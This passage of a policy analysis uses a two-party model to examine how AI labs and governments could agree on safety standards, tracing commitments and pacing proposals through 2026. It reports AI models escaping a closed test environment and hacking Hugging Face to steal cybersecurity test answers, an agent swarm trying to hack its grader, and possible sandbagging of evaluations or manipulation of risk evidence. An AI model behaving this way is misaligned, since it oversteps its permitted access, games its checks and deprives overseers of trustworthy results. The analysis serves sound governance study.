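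The tests that trigger a standard's requirements can also stop being useful as models improve. A review of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company's best task-based evaluations of automated research have *saturated*, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. A standard for models two generations away could name the body that will choose the benchmark and the rules for choosing it, since it can't simply name today's benchmark.

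Even an accurate trigger is of little use if other parties can't check it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could speed up other developers. This is a serious problem for any standard based on research speed, because the evidence a rival needs to trust the trigger may also help it catch up. The rival then has to rely on an intermediary such as METR. An intermediary can earn the rival's trust by being willing to disagree with the developer. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk.

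The parties need to check the response as well as the trigger. According to the review of the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. An outside party that had verified only the trigger would have believed that the response was in force throughout.

Conditional payments give the parties a further reason to influence the result. With the refund, Y receives 1 if the test is clean. If Y builds the models, it might train them to do badly on the test or give the testers too little time. X has the opposite incentive and might press for tests that are easy to fail. OpenAI's leaders have proposed perplexity (how well a model predicts text) as a yardstick. A single number like this is easy to compare but gives developers one target to manipulate. The models may also manipulate the evidence.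 Anthropic says in its policy that at its highest threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment, so reviewers should consider whether the systems have done this.

The wording of a standard can remove one of these incentives. A standard that starts after an alarm and one that stops after a clean result have the same effect unless the test is inconclusive, in which case only the second applies. X and Y would then keep their original estimates, at which both prefer the standard to nothing, X by 5 and Y by 1. If there is a 20% chance of an inconclusive test, and the standard is only a small burden until the result is due, the second version is worth 1.0 more to X and 0.2 more to Y. It also removes any reason for Y to obstruct the test, since only a clean result would lift the standard.

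Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would file if-then plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would list thresholds, the actions they trigger and the resources set aside for those actions. A party that failed to act when its own threshold was met could forfeit a bond. A large enough bond would work like the penalty that holds Y to the standard. The registry would suit parties with different priors well, because they can tell each other what they would do about a danger even if they can't agree on its probability. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

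### When to relax an international limit

Company frameworks mostly specify when to tighten safeguards, but an international limit on AI development also needs a rule for loosening it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how the NATO countries and China might end or relax a cap on the computing power used to train a model. He assumes they could punish violations only weakly, so a country would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

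Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side withdraw after "extraordinary events" that jeopardized its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members don't recognize its withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, would end for every member if one gave notice, as Japan eventually did.

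The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is the closest precedent for learning first and setting terms later. Its members committed mainly to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. No country has withdrawn from either. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for this order, so he would impose limits at once and postpone only the decision on how to relax them.

He judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to each country, and whether they have a good precedent. His ratings on the first three are:

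| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

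The most accurate condition for relaxing a limit is one of the hardest to write down. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen far enough, but the experts might be more or less cautious than the governments. Or they could require a technical result, such as a model that resists attempts to get harmful answers from it. Finke describes one test in which people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limit too soon.

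Both sides could also manipulate these conditions. Companies that stand to profit would try to satisfy the wording even if the danger had not fallen, and opponents of AI could try to keep the limit in force after it had become unnecessary. If the condition were a period without AI-related incidents, someone could deliberately cause an incident. The absence of incidents under the limit would also be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

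Finke recommends a five-year agreement. It would set up a new organization at the start to propose, during those five years, conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and he wanted members to have time to respond if an outsider started to build one. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI.

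Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, assuming that the members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He expects less worried countries to care more about sovereignty and verifiability. A party like Y would therefore want an easier exit than a party like X, and the exit terms could become as contentious as the limit.

He requires the members to approve the relaxation conditions because some will be more worried than others, and the organization might otherwise choose conditions that some find too lax or too strict. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, a single country that wants the limit to end can block it. Finke suggests that the approval of a chosen group of members could be enough. X and Y's example gives a rough estimate of what the choice of rule is worth to each party. If the standard costs nothing once it ends, a rule that ends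 it after a clean result unless both parties renew it gives Y the same outcome as waiting for the test. A rule that continues it unless both agree to stop gives X the same outcome as an early start. X should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.76 for the second rule, and Y should accept anything above 0.28.

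## What AI companies and governments have agreed on, 2023 to 2026

AI companies and governments have made several rounds of public commitments since 2023. If the theory is right, parties that disagree about the danger should first agree on steps that are easy to take or that produce evidence, and accept real limits only after something alarms the less worried parties. The commitments so far fit this pattern fairly well, but they also fit some explanations that have little to do with danger.

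### Promises made before the evidence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. No leading lab announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a competing lab, xAI, a few months later.

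In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or seriously deceive people, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is an argument about the option value of waiting. In X and Y's terms, there was not yet a test to wait for. The letter's supporters could answer that governments would have had useful work to do in those six months even if alignment researchers did not.

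In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50%, and it didn't commit signatories to anything. Seven companies made voluntary pledges to the Biden administration on managing AI's risks in July 2023, and a White House (2023) fact sheet announced pledges from eight more in September.

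The most specific early agreement came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks stating when the risk from a model would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that point. Each company chose its own thresholds, so the agreement did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

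Anthropic did not want detailed legislation at this stage. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping the evidence they produced would help in designing stricter rules later. This was close to Y's plan to wait for the test, but it added rules to make sure there would be results.

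### The alarms of spring and summer 2026

By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios, the company revealed on April 7 that the model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

The US government responded within weeks. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The agreements also cover testing after release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under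 which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. That month the administration also used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company strengthened their security.

So the government was willing to use force after an alarm, but no published rule defined what would count as one. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August and kept it secret, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Several leading companies had reviewed the framework with officials and knew what was in it. Other developers and foreign governments did not, so they could take no reassurance from it about what the leading companies would do.

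On June 4 Anthropic called for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* summarizes the company's evidence that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and that engineers were shipping around eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Anthropic suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It said all the leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

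Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't consider the call for a slowdown genuine. He saw "zero chance" of one and added that, leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never agree. The timing also made people suspicious, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt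 "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its own training because of it.

### Asking for tools instead of a slowdown

One week later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one.

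People with very different estimates of the danger could agree on this request, as X and Y's payoffs show. With outside enforcement, adopting the standard after an alarm is worth 1.28 more to Y than never adopting it, and 4.24 more to X. Both gains require that someone has built the tools to check and enforce the standard by the time the alarm sounds. Y would therefore help pay for those tools, even though Y doesn't want the standard yet.

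The signatories were also thinking about what each party believed about the others' beliefs. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Signatures from the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and from Anthropic's chief executive made it harder for anyone at those companies to assume that rivals were unconcerned. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios, so the signatories had not all arrived at the same opinion independently.

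### Nine hours in September

More leaders began to say that AI development should slow. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had "shared safety bars". An Anthropic researcher resigned, warning about the threat to humanity. With midterm elections less than two months away, members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker of the House to keep the House in session and act on AI.

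On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents cooperated, some sacrificing themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

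His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
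- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Each step needs more parties than the one before, and the evaluators would supply the verification that the later steps require. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order. Huamani and Chan report that he also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

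*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the response to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whom Giansiracusa had expected never to slow down, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work.

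They had not agreed on what "slow" meant, or on what outside evaluators would be allowed to see. They also disagreed about how much they could do before the government acted. Amodei thought that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. Altman welcomed federal standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He promised to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators.

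### Capture, commerce and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve the regulated companies. This test is only partly fair. X refuses to follow the standard alone even though it sincerely fears the danger, so a company's refusal to slow down alone would be weak evidence that its fears are insincere. But Sacks challenged two leading rivals at once, and they could have slowed down together.

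OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has announced that it is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Both steps are some evidence against Sacks's charge, although outsiders can't easily tell how much either company gave up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed to slow down. The argument for agreeing behind a veil of uncertainty implies that the leader would resist, because a standard holds back its best product. But a leader might welcome a slowdown that kept every company in its current place. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would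 give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which reassures a leader but appeals less to a company that hopes to overtake it.

Concern about China limits how much American companies would slow down. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Berkowitz adds that nobody in China seemed to be changing their mind in a similar way.

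The parties agree more about which dangers matter. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that American, Chinese and other policies all address cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. Chinese frameworks also call for testing the most capable models before release. In May the US Treasury Secretary said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes a later White House step to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

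These measures mostly protect both countries from third parties or accidents, and neither has to make concessions to the other. A limit on the pace of AI development would require such concessions, so agreement on a list of dangers is weak evidence that the two governments could agree on a limit.

### An accord that both sides could like

President Trump resisted the call for a slowdown, but on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. One clause responds directly to the summer's alarms. Under it, Mascellino reports, companies should make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord provides for controls and audits, but none of its four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

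In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) notes that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, so one person could support it as a step towards regulation and another as a substitute for regulation.

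This resembles Mongin's spurious unanimity. People who wanted self-policing will be disappointed if Congress passes a strict law, and Amodei will be disappointed if it never does. The accord could still be useful in the meantime, since both sides want the audits to happen. Basu notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent auditor with access to such warnings might have made them harder to ignore.

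### A limit measured by perplexity

In November OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a shared limit. A language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of data, a stage called *pretraining*. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that they are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is lower when predictions are better.

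Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that other methods mainly harness it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of his published figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on private code kept out of training. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

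Pachocki wants labs to agree on an initial limit and to go past it only once they can monitor their models well enough to meet a specific goal. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal for a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

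X and Y could use such a limit as a trigger that doesn't depend on either's estimate of the danger. For example, they might agree that nobody may go below a loss of 0.70 without specified safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss figures and explaining why they would make a poor limit. Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.70 at one lab may not mean the same at another. Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

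This makes a limit on loss easy to get around. A lab could stop pretraining at a loss of 0.71 and spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement learning, which would make the model more capable without changing its recorded loss. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". If so, the limit would push developers towards the training that most needs oversight.

If the parties came to believe that developers could avoid most of the cap's effect, Y would also be the first to drop out. X would prefer a standard to none even if it removed only a sixth of the danger, but Y would want one only if it removed at least half.

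Some of these problems seem fixable. An outside evaluator could measure every lab's models on the same hidden text, and a limit could combine loss with tests of the finished model. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays do not mention outside checks, while Kaplan's post includes evaluators working inside the labs. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because labs are learning to get more from the same amount of computing.

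The exchange was also useful apart from its conclusion, because each company gave up some secrecy. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish the figures because they would show competitors where it stood. Anthropic then published its own figures within two weeks. A rival learns more about a company's intentions from such disclosures than from another statement of concern.

### Rules that act before release and rules that act later

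The proposals for government action differ most clearly in when they would take effect.

| Measure | When it acts | What it can do to a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal | Before development | Make the most advanced AI illegal |
| Amodei's principles for legislation, November | During development and before release | Limit the speed of progress, as well as require testing |
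| Anthropic's proposed law, June | Before release, with power to reverse it | Let the government block the model or withdraw it |
| Trump's executive order, June | Up to 30 days before release | Give the government access, but no power to block |
| Incident rules in California and New York | After something goes wrong | Require the developer to report it |

Another proposal in Congress, the draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would use computing power to define which systems it regulates. According to GCSP, its threshold would be comparable to the roughly 10²⁶ calculations that South Korea uses as a reference point. Developers can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before anyone knows what the model can do, so such a threshold can take effect early. It will become a worse guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to build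 equally capable models with less computing power.

Approval before release works like a standard that starts after an alarm. It suits a party like Y if little harm can happen before the test. The Hugging Face attack is a strong counterexample to that condition. OpenAI said one of the two models was an internal research prototype it never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. In the running example, Y prefers an early standard once more than 17.5% of the danger falls before the test. The share may be higher than that for a government that learns about models only when companies want to sell them.

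Amodei's position moved in this direction during 2026. His June proposal compares AI models to aircraft, which need technical testing before they carry passengers, and he wrote that it would be premature to go much further. By November he wanted a law that would require risk assessments from companies, have models tested and audited, put outside evaluators inside each company, stop AI-driven research from speeding up into full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The last three measures concern what happens inside a company before release. He still considered stopping AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

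Amodei's confidence that careful development can make the risks very small is still disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Someone who starts with a higher estimate of the danger can accept all five principles and still think them far too weak.

### Why did the leaders change their position?

September's public consensus may have emerged because the leaders became more worried, because they learned that their rivals were worried too, or because racing became less profitable. X and Y's payoff table shows how any one of these changes could be enough to produce such a consensus.

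| What changes | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y's probability of danger | 0.2 | 0.5 | Y adopts if it thinks X is at least 50% likely to |
| Y's gain from skipping alone | 2 | 0.5 | Y adopts if it thinks X is at least 80% likely to |
| Each party's confidence that the other will adopt, if both put the danger at 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Both adopt, since each needs 0.4 |

The leaders' own accounts are the first evidence that their beliefs changed. Amodei and Altman both cite the Hugging Face attack, and most of the calls for a slowdown came after it. But both had signed the statement on extinction three years earlier, so the idea that AI could be catastrophic was not new to them. They seem to have changed their minds about how soon the danger would arrive. That would be enough to move a party from waiting to acting, as it was for Y.

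Second-order beliefs (beliefs about what others believe) probably explain the speed of the response on September 12. The leaders probably learned little about AI between 10 a.m. and 7 p.m. that day, but they did learn what their rivals were willing to say in public, and each endorsement made the next one less risky. This explains the timing of their statements better than it explains their beliefs. Altman, for example, had already said in July that pacing was in everyone's interest.

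Commercial and political interests changed in the same months. Voters disliked data centers, Congress was threatening to act, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Export controls had also shown that a company could suddenly lose its best products. These pressures reduce the gain from racing ahead, even for a leader who thinks the danger is small. OpenAI said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the delay may have been less costly than it looked, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

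The public record isn't enough to separate these explanations, because the same events affected all three. An AI system that hacks another company is evidence of danger, gives every lab reason to think its rivals are alarmed, and makes regulation more likely. Separating the explanations would require knowing what the leaders privately thought about the danger and about one another before the summer, and how those views changed.

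Even a sincere endorsement doesn't show which game a company is in. Before the test, Y could honestly say that everyone should slow down, yet it would still skip the standard if X adopted it. All the leaders who endorsed pacing in September could have been in Y's position. Nothing they have agreed to since has required any of them to hold back when they were free to overtake a rival that was also holding back.

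Amodei and Altman have both welcomed federal rules in general terms, but their response to a bill with a specific penalty that applied to everyone should be a better test of their sincerity than their essays. Y would gain from such a penalty, because it would secure the joint adoption that Y wants but can't promise by itself. A leader who endorsed pacing only to avoid regulation would have reason to oppose it.
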